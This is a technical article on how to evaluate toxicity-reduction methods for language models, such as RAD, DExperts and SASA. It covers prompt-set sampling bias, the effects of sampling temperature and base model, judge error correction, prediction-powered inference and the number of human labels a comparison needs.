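Because of step 2, half of the sampled sentences were toxic, although Perspective rated only 2.1% of the pages in OpenWebText toxic. Toxicity is usually confined to one half of a sentence, so many toxic sentences have a harmless opening. About 50,000 sentences scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than 22,000 prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts (35%) must be openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic.

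The non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are probably more likely than ordinary text to lead to toxic output, even if their wording is harmless. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2's toxicity probability was 33% with no prompt and 48% with these prompts, so the well-known 48% figure probably overstates the risk for everyday openings.

*GLaM* notes that, because of how RealToxicityPrompts was sampled, the human-written continuations of its low-toxicity prompts are relatively toxic. A language model's continuations match the prompt's toxicity much more closely. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.51 for non-toxic ones.

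Liu and colleagues drew the non-toxic 10K subset at random from the non-toxic prompts, so at least 3,500 of its prompts should be openings of toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues included a prompt in the challenging subset if each of five models wrote at least one continuation scoring 0.9. The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two modes of CTRL, a 2019 model that can imitate different kinds of text. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 such prompts, while the subset that Saglam and Kalogerias used has 1,199. Many of the prompts are toxic themselves, and others end in a way that invites abuse, for example with an opening quotation mark or "full of".

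### Why selected prompts look milder the second time

A prompt can qualify as challenging because it reliably produces abuse or because the models happened to write something abusive when it was first tested. If researchers repeat the test, the average toxicity score falls even without a toxicity control, because some of the original abuse was due to chance, an effect known as regression to the mean.

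As an invented example, suppose a dataset contains 500 very risky prompts, for which 10% of continuations score 0.9 or more, and 20,000 moderately risky ones, for which 3% do. All five models behave alike and write 25 continuations of each prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Chance that one model reaches 0.9 | Chance that all five do | Prompts selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very risky | 500 | 92.8% | 68.9% | about 345 |
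| Moderately risky | 20,000 | 53.3% | 4.3% | about 861 |

The selected set has about 1,205 prompts, most of them only moderately risky. In the selection run, all five models reached 0.9 on every prompt. A sixth identical model continuing the same prompts would reach 0.9 on only 65% of them. Compared with the selection run, a control that does nothing would therefore appear to reduce the rate by about a third.

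The judge's mistakes have a similar effect. Selecting for high scores favours text that the judge scores too high, and a later version of the judge may correct those errors. This probably accounts for part of the fall in RTP's scores between 2020 and 2023.

Regression to the mean seems to have been small for GPT-2 on the real challenging subset. Saglam and Kalogerias measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.912 for GPT-2 Large without control, using 25 continuations at temperature 1.0. Each prompt had reached at least 0.9 with a smaller GPT-2 in 2020, so the average cannot have fallen by more than 0.09. Requiring a high score from all five models probably excluded most prompts that had scored high by chance.

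For Qwen3-4B, the same measurement gave only 0.589. Chance variation in the 2020 results is unlikely to explain such a difference. The prompts were chosen because they caused problems for models from 2018 to 2020, and a newer model with different training may respond to them differently.

Rerunning the uncontrolled model with fresh samples and the same version of the judge, as Saglam and Kalogerias did, fixes both problems. The bias comes back if an evaluator picks prompts by the uncontrolled model's scores and then reuses those scores as the baseline.

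### One control on four prompt sets

Deng and Raffel tested RAD on the non-toxic 10K subset. Saglam and Kalogerias tested it on the challenging subset, on BOLD, and on AttaQ, a set of 1,402 adversarial questions. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large without control and with RAD at β = 100.

| Prompts | Temperature | Continuations per prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Reduction | Toxicity probability |
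|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic 10K | not stated | 25 | 0.384 → 0.148 | 61% | 25.7% → 0.5% |
| Challenging | 1.0 | 25 | 0.912 → 0.366 | 60% | 99.1% → 22.6% |
| Challenging | 0.1 | 3 | 0.591 → 0.134 | 77% | 63.9% → 4.6% |
| AttaQ | 0.1 | 3 | 0.179 → 0.089 | 50% | 7.2% → 0.5% |
| BOLD | 0.1 | 3 | 0.059 → 0.031 | 47% | 1.4% → 0.0% |

RAD lowers expected maximum toxicity by almost the same percentage in the first two rows. The absolute reduction is more than twice as large on the challenging prompts (0.546 against 0.236), but the share of prompts that still fail is 45 times as high. RAD could therefore look equally good, better or much worse on the challenging prompts, depending on which number a paper reports.

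With RAD, GPT-2 is about as toxic on challenging prompts (0.366 and 22.6%) as it is without control on non-toxic ones (0.384 and 25.7%). A developer who expects hostile prompts should therefore not rely on the 0.5% figure.

The two rows differ in more than their prompts. Deng and Raffel used their own code with 20 candidate tokens and the 2023 version of Perspective. Saglam and Kalogerias used a later version of Perspective and an optimised implementation of RAD from an IBM toolkit. They found that it worked better in their setting than the original, so the code is unlikely to explain the higher failure rate. Temperature probably doesn't explain it either, because Deng and Raffel's formula has no temperature term, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.0. The change in Perspective could have moved the figures in either direction.

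### Low and high temperature

Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts at two temperatures. The percentages in the table are reductions in expected maximum toxicity relative to the uncontrolled model.

| Method | Temperature 0.1, 3 continuations | Temperature 1.0, 25 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.591 | 0.912 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 (2%) | 0.501 (45%) |
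| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 (2%) | 0.448 (51%) |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 (65%) | 0.519 (43%) |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 (77%) | 0.366 (60%) |
| TIDE | 0.156 (74%) | 0.324 (64%) |

SASA uses the language model's internal representations to separate toxic from non-toxic text, and favours tokens that keep the text on the non-toxic side. It does almost nothing at temperature 0.1, but nearly halves expected maximum toxicity at 1.0. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at low temperature nearly all the probability falls on one token, and SASA's adjustments are too small to shift it to another.

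A low sampling temperature can cancel a toxicity control or strengthen it, depending on whether the program applies the control before or after dividing the logits by the temperature. Suppose a toxic token leads a harmless one by 2 logit points and the control adds 3 points to the harmless token. At temperature 1.0, the harmless token ends up 1 point ahead in either order. At 0.1, the division turns the toxic token's lead into 20 points, so adding the 3 points afterward still leaves it 17 ahead. If the program adds them before the division, the harmless token's 1-point lead becomes 10 and the toxic token almost never appears.

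At β = 50 and temperature 1.0, SASA has a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity than RAD (0.501 against 0.519), although RAD's is much lower at temperature 0.1. β means different things in the two methods, so comparing them at the same β is not fair. RAD at β = 75 has nearly the same perplexity as SASA (11.30 against 11.53) and a clearly lower expected maximum toxicity, 0.401.

The number of continuations changed along with the temperature, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. Without control, GPT-2's toxicity probability rose from 63.9% with three continuations to 99.1% with 25. If every prompt were equally risky, 99.1% with 25 continuations would correspond to about 43% with three, though the real figure could be higher because risk varies between prompts. The extra continuations may therefore explain the whole increase, and GPT-2 may even write toxic text less often at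 the higher temperature.

TIDE also worked differently in the two tests. At temperature 1.0, it averaged the scores of eight continuations each time it evaluated the prompt's embeddings. This takes 72 continuations per round, or about 160 for an average prompt. TIDE's toxicity score was 0.042 lower than RAD's at β = 100, but its perplexity was higher (13.98 against 12.22). Saglam and Kalogerias tested no stronger setting of RAD at this temperature, so we can't tell from these results which method is less toxic at equal fluency.

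They defend low temperatures as standard for chat systems and safety-sensitive uses, and regard the high-temperature test mainly as a stress test for methods that change the token distribution. That is a fair reason to report low-temperature results. But SASA's results show that a method's performance at 0.1 is a poor guide to its performance at 1.0, so developers need results at the temperature they will use.

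### Different sampling rules for the baseline

A reported gain can also come partly from a change in the sampling rule. When Deng and Raffel tested RAD on LLaMA, the uncontrolled model used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, while RAD chose from the 20 most probable tokens. The measured difference therefore reflects both the steering and the change in sampling. The effect of the sampling change on toxicity may be small, since RAD scored almost the same with 20 and 50 candidates at β = 10. Running RAD with β set to zero, which removes the steering, would measure that effect directly.

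Liu and colleagues avoided this problem for DExperts by reweighting only the tokens in the base model's nucleus, so both versions of the model choose from the same candidates.

The PPLM results of Gehman and colleagues are harder to interpret. Besides drawing fewer samples, PPLM ran on a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and sampled from the 10 most probable tokens. The uncontrolled GPT-2 had 124 million parameters and used nucleus sampling. Gehman and colleagues found that models of the two sizes were similarly toxic, so any distortion is more likely to come from the sampling rule than from model size.

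### The base model

The next table shows how RAD's effect at β = 100 varies with the language model. The non-toxic results are from Deng and Raffel, and the others are from Saglam and Kalogerias.

| Test | Base model | Expected maximum toxicity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic 10K, 25 continuations | GPT-2 Large | 0.384 → 0.148 | 61% |
| | LLaMA 7B | 0.338 → 0.221 | 35% |
| | LLaMA 65B | 0.337 → 0.232 | 31% |
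| Challenging, temperature 1.0, 25 continuations | GPT-2 Large | 0.912 → 0.366 | 60% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.589 → 0.481 | 18% |
| Challenging, temperature 0.1, 3 continuations | GPT-2 Large | 0.591 → 0.134 | 77% |
| | Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 → 0.149 | 73% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 → 0.167 | 71% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.341 → 0.129 | 62% |

RAD is only about half as effective on LLaMA as on GPT-2, and LLaMA 7B with RAD still produces a toxic continuation for 7.2% of prompts. The 7B and 65B models give similar results, so size matters little. Deng and Raffel think the cause may be the tokeniser. RAD's reward model is a GPT-2 and splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2 Large, but LLaMA splits it differently, so the reward model may misjudge LLaMA's unfinished text. They suggest building the reward model from a small model in the same family as the base model.

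The DExperts results fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues applied their GPT-2 experts to GPT-3 Ada, which shares GPT-2's vocabulary, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. This 44% reduction is slightly larger than the 40% they measured on GPT-2 Large.

The low-temperature results fit the tokenizer-mismatch explanation less well. Gemma and Llama 3.1 also split text differently from GPT-2, but RAD worked almost as well on them. A mismatch may matter less at low temperature, or three continuations may be too few to reveal RAD's failures. Qwen is the clearest example of how much the settings matter, as RAD's reduction on it is 62% in one test and 18% in the other.

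At temperature 1.0, Qwen's perplexity fell from 7.59 without control to 6.47 with RAD at β = 50. Steering normally raises perplexity, so the fall also suggests that the sampling rule changed. Sampling from a shorter list of candidate tokens would explain it.

None of these results shows how much a control would improve a commercial chatbot, because the models had no safety training. If an instruction-tuned model already writes very little toxic text, a control can remove very little, and even the challenging prompts may elicit too little to distinguish good controls from mediocre ones.

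### Prompt sets with little toxicity to remove

Even without control, pretrained models rarely produce toxic text on BOLD prompts. The toxicity probability of Llama 3.1-8B was 0.3%, or about 70 of the 23,679 prompts, and Qwen3-4B's rounded to zero. On Qwen, expected maximum toxicity varied only between 0.030 and 0.022 as RAD's β went from 10 to 500. Texts with such scores are nearly all harmless, so the difference is weak evidence about whether RAD reduces abuse.

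BOLD is more useful for measuring what a control does to ordinary text. Toxification Reversal, a method that steers a model's activations away from a direction found with toxicity-inducing prompts, cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on BOLD from 1.4% to 0.2% but raised perplexity by 59%, from 4.80 to 7.62. RAD at β = 100 raised perplexity by only 8%, and its toxicity probability rounded to zero.

AttaQ leaves more room to reduce toxicity, at least with some models. Without control, its toxicity probability was 10.1% for Llama 3.1-8B but 1.6%, or about 22 prompts, for Qwen3-4B. Toxicity is also an incomplete measure for adversarial questions, because a model can answer a dangerous question politely and Perspective would give that answer a low score.

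ToxiGen prompts elicit much more toxicity because they are statements about minority groups, many of them hateful. *Detoxification for LLM* reports toxicity probabilities of 54% to 79% for four uncontrolled models on statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, with Detoxify as the judge and 25 continuations per prompt. GPT2-XL's figure fell from 54% to 40% on statements about physical and mental disability, so the results also depend on which groups the prompts target.

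Multilingual sets such as PolygloToxicityPrompts and RTP-LX, an adaptation of RTP, extend this kind of test to other languages. The above comparisons of RAD, DExperts, SASA and TIDE all use English prompts. An English steering signal may work poorly in another language, and so may the judge.

### Rankings that change

Rankings of controls are not always reliable when the test changes, because the controls do not all gain or lose by the same proportion. The table gives expected maximum toxicity for GPT-2 Large. The non-toxic results use 25 continuations and the 2023 version of Perspective, and the rest use three continuations at temperature 0.1 and a later version of Perspective.

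| Method | Non-toxic 10K | Challenging | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.384 | 0.591 | 0.179 | 0.059 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.527 | 0.165 | 0.052 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.297 | 0.155 | 0.051 |
| Toxification Reversal | – | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.040 |

DExperts beats GeDi on the non-toxic prompts but does far worse on the challenging ones, where it lowers toxicity by only 11%. The low temperature may be responsible. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1.0, the first has about 98% at 0.1, so a nucleus with p = 0.9 contains only that token. DExperts reweights only tokens in the nucleus, so it would have no alternative to promote. This explanation assumes that the code applies the temperature before selecting the nucleus. Testing DExperts on the challenging prompts at temperature 1.0 would show whether the prompts or the temperature caused the reversal.

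The toxicity ranking of GeDi and Toxification Reversal also changes with the prompt set, this time at a constant temperature. GeDi is less toxic than Toxification Reversal on the challenging prompts but more toxic on AttaQ and BOLD. On each set, however, the less toxic method also has the higher perplexity, so the ranking may change only because each method steers more strongly on some prompts than on others.

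Rankings can also change with the base model. *Detoxification for LLM* compares DExperts with LM-Steer, which steers a model by transforming its word embeddings. It reports toxicity probabilities on the same ToxiGen prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Base model | No control | LM-Steer | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 42% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 46% | 45% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 75% | 60% |
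| Falcon-7B | 59% | 39% | 29% |

LM-Steer performs better than DExperts on GPT2-XL, about the same on Llama 2, and worse on Falcon and OPT. On Falcon, their perplexities are almost the same (28.5 and 28.2), so DExperts did not gain its lead by giving up more fluency. On OPT, DExperts has a higher perplexity than LM-Steer (26.7 against 22.4), which may explain part of its lead. A study that tested only one of these models could therefore have favored either method, depending on the model.

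## How can a control be evaluated soundly now?

Without Perspective, the safest way to evaluate a toxicity control is to run several open judges on all the text and have people label a random sample of both the steered and unsteered text. The judges can score hundreds of thousands of continuations cheaply. The human labels show how often the judges are wrong, which may differ between steered and unsteered text.

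### A protocol for a RAD-style control

Suppose a lab wants to know whether RAD makes Llama 2 7B less toxic, and whether it works better than DExperts. The lab would compare the model with no control, with RAD and with DExperts.

1. Write down the definition of toxicity and the main outcome before generating any text. A good main outcome is the share of continuations that most readers would call toxic. This prevents the lab from picking the most flattering metric afterwards.
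2. Keep the judges' training data and base models separate from those of the steering model. If RAD's reward model learned from Jigsaw comments, at least one judge should have learned from something else. This limits the errors they share.
3. Use two judges of different lineage and freeze both. The lab should save the weights and the threshold, and for a language-model judge also the full prompt and sampling settings. Two judges can expose a ranking that depends on one judge's quirks, and frozen versions prevent drift.
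4. Tune everything on prompts that are not in the test, including β, the thresholds and the judge's prompt. Otherwise the chosen settings may partly fit the test prompts.
5. Regenerate every baseline and score all the text in one batch. RAD with β set to zero should be one of the baselines, because it has RAD's sampling rule without the steering. The lab should publish every continuation so that others can rescore them.
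6. Run each control at several strengths and compare toxicity at equal perplexity, with one reference model throughout. A control then can't win merely by steering harder.
7. Use several prompt sets at the temperature planned for real use. The non-toxic 10K subset represents ordinary openings, the challenging subset hostile ones, and BOLD shows what the control does to harmless text. Matched tweets in African-American and White-Aligned English test for damage to a dialect.
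8. Mix continuations from all arms in random order and have people label them without knowing which arm each came from. This is the only step that checks the judges against readers.

In step 2, the choice of reward model also affects how well the control works. For Llama 2, Troshin and colleagues built theirs from TinyLlama, a small model with the same tokeniser. At β = 100, RAD's expected maximum toxicity on the 7B model was 0.123, compared with 0.221 when Deng and Raffel steered the original LLaMA 7B with a GPT-2 reward model. The base models differ, and the versions of Perspective probably do too, but the result supports Deng and Raffel's suspicion that mismatched tokenisers weaken RAD. With a TinyLlama reward model, ShieldGemma is a safer judge than Llama Guard, because Meta built Llama Guard on Llama 2, which shares TinyLlama's tokeniser.

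Troshin and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Large also show why step 6 matters. At β = 100, their faster RAD trained on Jigsaw labels had a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity than the original RAD (0.143 against 0.149), but its perplexity was higher (14.79 against 12.64). At β = 200, the original reaches a perplexity of about 15 and scores 0.115, clearly better than the faster version's 0.143. The original also scores lower with their RoBERTa judge (0.039 against 0.084).

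In step 8, raters should also answer a question about quality. Suau and colleagues asked their raters which continuation had more rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and then which one seemed to belong more with the prompt. Evaluators can cross-tabulate the answers to check whether a control reduces toxicity only by producing incoherent text. Among pairs they found equally coherent, raters judged AURA's text less toxic in 35% and more toxic in 6%, so its advantage did not depend on incoherence.

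### Finding a judge outside the Jigsaw family

Replacing Perspective with the open classifier that agrees with it best favours classifiers trained on Jigsaw data. Suau and colleagues compared seven classifiers with Perspective and chose the one with the highest Cohen's kappa. That classifier was trained on data from all three Jigsaw competitions, and their method, AURA, uses Jigsaw sentences to find the neurons it dampens. They say they checked the training data to avoid overlap. The judge may have been trained on different sentences, but both sets were labelled under the same annotation scheme.

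The table shows five of the seven classifiers. Perspective flagged 55.7% of the texts. The last column gives the highest possible kappa, given the shares of texts that Perspective and the other classifier flagged.

| Training data | Texts flagged | Kappa with Perspective | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw competitions | 41.2% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| OLID (offensive social media posts) | 75.6% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
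| Collection of 13 datasets | 17.1% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Davidson and colleagues (hateful and offensive tweets) | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Founta and colleagues (abusive tweets) | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Some of the low kappa values are mostly due to the classifiers' thresholds. The classifier in the last row flagged so few texts that its kappa could not have exceeded 0.10, even if Perspective had flagged all of them too. The OLID classifier's kappa was fairly close to its maximum, so it is a plausible second judge once the lab has adjusted its threshold against a small set of human labels. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets disagrees with Perspective for reasons other than its threshold, but these figures can't show which of the two is wrong.

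A general language model prompted with the lab's definition is another candidate. It needs no toxicity labels, but its pretraining data may include Civil Comments, and developers seldom publish enough about that data to rule this out.

### Why each arm needs its own error rates

A judge's sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves unflagged. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

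flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites that paper in its discussion of language-model judges.

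Suppose a judge flags 10% of continuations before steering and 2% after. If its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity 0.98, the true rate before steering is 0.08 / 0.78, or 10.3%. With the same values, the true rate after steering is zero, because false alarms alone would account for the 2%.

But steering can change both sensitivity and specificity. If the steering signal and the judge miss the same kinds of toxicity, steering removes mainly the toxic texts that the judge would have caught. Suppose sensitivity on steered text is only 0.3 and specificity is 0.99. The true rate is then 0.01 / 0.29, or 3.4%. The reduction is 80% by the judge's figures, but the true reduction is 66%. The example looks like this with 10,000 continuations per arm.

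| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 821 | 103 |
| Toxic, missed | 205 | 241 |
| Harmless, flagged | 179 | 97 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 8,795 | 9,559 |

The control removed seven-eighths of the toxicity the judge can detect and none of the toxicity it misses. No calculation based on the judge's flags alone could distinguish this outcome from a complete removal of toxicity, so the lab needs human labels of steered text.

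*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled, then calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the main test. The calibration set's uncertainty matters a lot when toxicity is rare, because a random sample of 300 steered continuations would contain only about 10 toxic ones. If the judge caught 3 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even with specificity known to be 0.99, the corrected toxicity rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

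The same 300 labels give a much better estimate if the lab just counts the toxic texts. Ten out of 300 is 3.3%, with an interval of about 2% to 6%. The correction is therefore more useful for working out how wrong a judge would have to be to overturn a result. In the example, the judge's sensitivity on steered text would have to be as low as about 11% for the control to have had no real effect. A lab with no budget for labels can at least report that figure.

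### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Counting human labels ignores the thousands of texts that only the judge has scored. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate in a form equivalent to

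estimated rate = λ × (judge's average on unlabelled texts) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on labelled texts

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to counting human labels. At λ = 1 it takes the judge's flagged rate and adds the judge's average error on the labelled texts.

For example, people label 500 of the 10,000 steered continuations and find 17 toxic (3.4%), while the judge flags 11 of the same 500 (2.2%). The judge flags 2.0% of the other 9,500. At λ = 1, the estimate is 2.0% + 3.4% − 2.2% = 3.2%. This is below the human-labelled rate of 3.4% because the labelled sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged texts than the rest.

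The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is badly biased. A Jigsaw-derived judge therefore does not invalidate the result in an arm where people have labelled a random sample, although it may add little precision. Finding an unrelated judge is much less of a concern in such an arm, but it still matters for prompt sets that nobody has labelled.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the method requires the labelled and unlabelled texts to be random draws from the same source and the predictor, here the judge, to be independent of them. Labels from the unsteered arm therefore can't correct the judge in the steered arm, and the lab can't tune the judge's prompt on the labels it later uses for the estimate.

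A poor judge can also make the result less precise. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can then give wider intervals than human labels alone, and chooses λ automatically to prevent this. When unlabelled texts far outnumber labelled ones, the best λ reduces the variance by a share equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the running example, that share is 62% before steering and 14% after. With the judge, 100 human labels therefore give the same precision as about 265 without it in the unsteered arm, and about 117 in the steered arm. At λ = 1, the judge would slightly increase the variance in the steered arm.

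Prediction-powered inference works best for the share of toxic continuations. It could also estimate toxicity probability at k = 25, but people would have to label all 25 continuations of each sampled prompt, which means 5,000 labels per arm for 200 prompts.

### How many human labels does a comparison need?

Rare toxicity makes human evaluation expensive, because most labels go to harmless text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

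n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled texts, ideally from n different prompts. The last row of the table uses a similar calculation for the ratio of two rates.

| Question | True rates | Labelled texts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control work on risky prompts? | 10% and 3% | about 190 |
| Does it work on ordinary prompts? | 1% and 0.2% | about 1,460 |
| Which of two controls is better on risky prompts? | 3% and 2% | about 3,820 |
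| Is the true reduction smaller than the judge's 80%? | 10.3% and 3.4% | about 1,070 |

Two hundred labels per arm can confirm that a strong control works, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain. With 500 per arm, the 95% interval around the 66% reduction still runs from about 43% to 80%. With 1,000, it runs from 51% to 77%, and prediction-powered inference, which also uses the judge's scores, narrows it to between 54% and 76%. Getting that narrower interval without the judge's scores would take about 1,350 labels per arm.

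For a typical comparison of one control with no control, 1,000 labels per arm is a reasonable target. Ranking two good controls takes several thousand per arm. The challenging subset has only 1,199 prompts, so labeling one continuation of each isn't enough to distinguish a 3% rate from a 2% rate.

Side-by-side comparisons need fewer texts than single-text labels when the difference is large, because raters can prefer one text even if neither is toxic. On average, Suau and colleagues' raters found AURA less toxic in 35% of pairs and the original model less toxic in 14%. About 85 pairs would be enough to detect that lead. For GPT2-XL the split was 28% to 23%, and confirming that lead would take about 1,600 pairs, but the study used only 100 per model. Pairwise results don't give a toxicity rate, so a developer who needs to know how much toxicity remains still needs single-text labels.

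### Advice, costs and objections

Hartmann and colleagues give shorter advice that agrees with most of this protocol. They want new projects to use clearly versioned open-weight models instead of closed services, and to disclose the parameters and system prompts of any language-model judge. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels whenever a project can collect them, with calibrated open classifiers as a supplement or fallback. They recommend their archive of Perspective scores only for historical comparisons.

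Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a shared replacement for Perspective, including fixed versions, a stated definition, separate validation for each language, and independence from the systems it evaluates. They cite EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness as an example of versioning. It is an open evaluation program whose contributors raise a task's version number whenever they change the task in a way that affects results. These proposals are sensible, but Hartmann and colleagues have not tested them or estimated what a replacement would cost.

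Suppose that three people rate 1,000 texts from each of two arms, at 30 seconds per rating. The 6,000 ratings would take 50 hours and cost $1,000 at $20 an hour, before platform fees. Most research groups could afford that once, but few could afford it for every strength, prompt set and base model. People should therefore label only the main comparison at matched perplexity, and automated judges can cover the rest.

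Harm to raters is harder to plan for. In this example, about 410 of the 6,000 ratings would involve a toxic text, and many of Welbl and colleagues' annotators reported that such work affected their well-being. More efficient sampling increases the exposure. In the unsteered arm, taking 22% of the labels from flagged texts instead of the natural 10%, and reweighting the results, would cut the variance to about a third but nearly double the number of toxic texts in the sample. In the steered arm, the best allocation cuts the variance by only 21%, because most of the remaining toxic texts are unflagged. A lab should warn raters, limit the length of sessions, pay people who stop early, and collect no more labels than its question requires.

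Because raters disagree about what counts as toxic, they can't reliably measure very low toxicity rates. If each rater independently calls 5% of harmless texts toxic, a majority of three will mislabel 0.7% of them. Even if raters caught every toxic text, a true reduction from 1% to 0.2% on ordinary prompts would then appear as a reduction from 1.7% to 0.9%, or 46% instead of 80%. Clearer instructions and a second review of texts with split votes would help, as long as the second raters also don't know which arm each text came from.

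Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong, and Hartmann and colleagues want evaluations to preserve that disagreement. Prediction-powered inference allows this, because the human label can be the share of raters who call a text toxic instead of the majority verdict. A lab can also estimate the reduction in toxicity separately for different groups of raters, which would show whether a control helps the people most often targeted by abuse. Each group then needs its own sample of about the size given above, and the lab has to collect personal information about its raters. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this privacy problem but do not resolve it.
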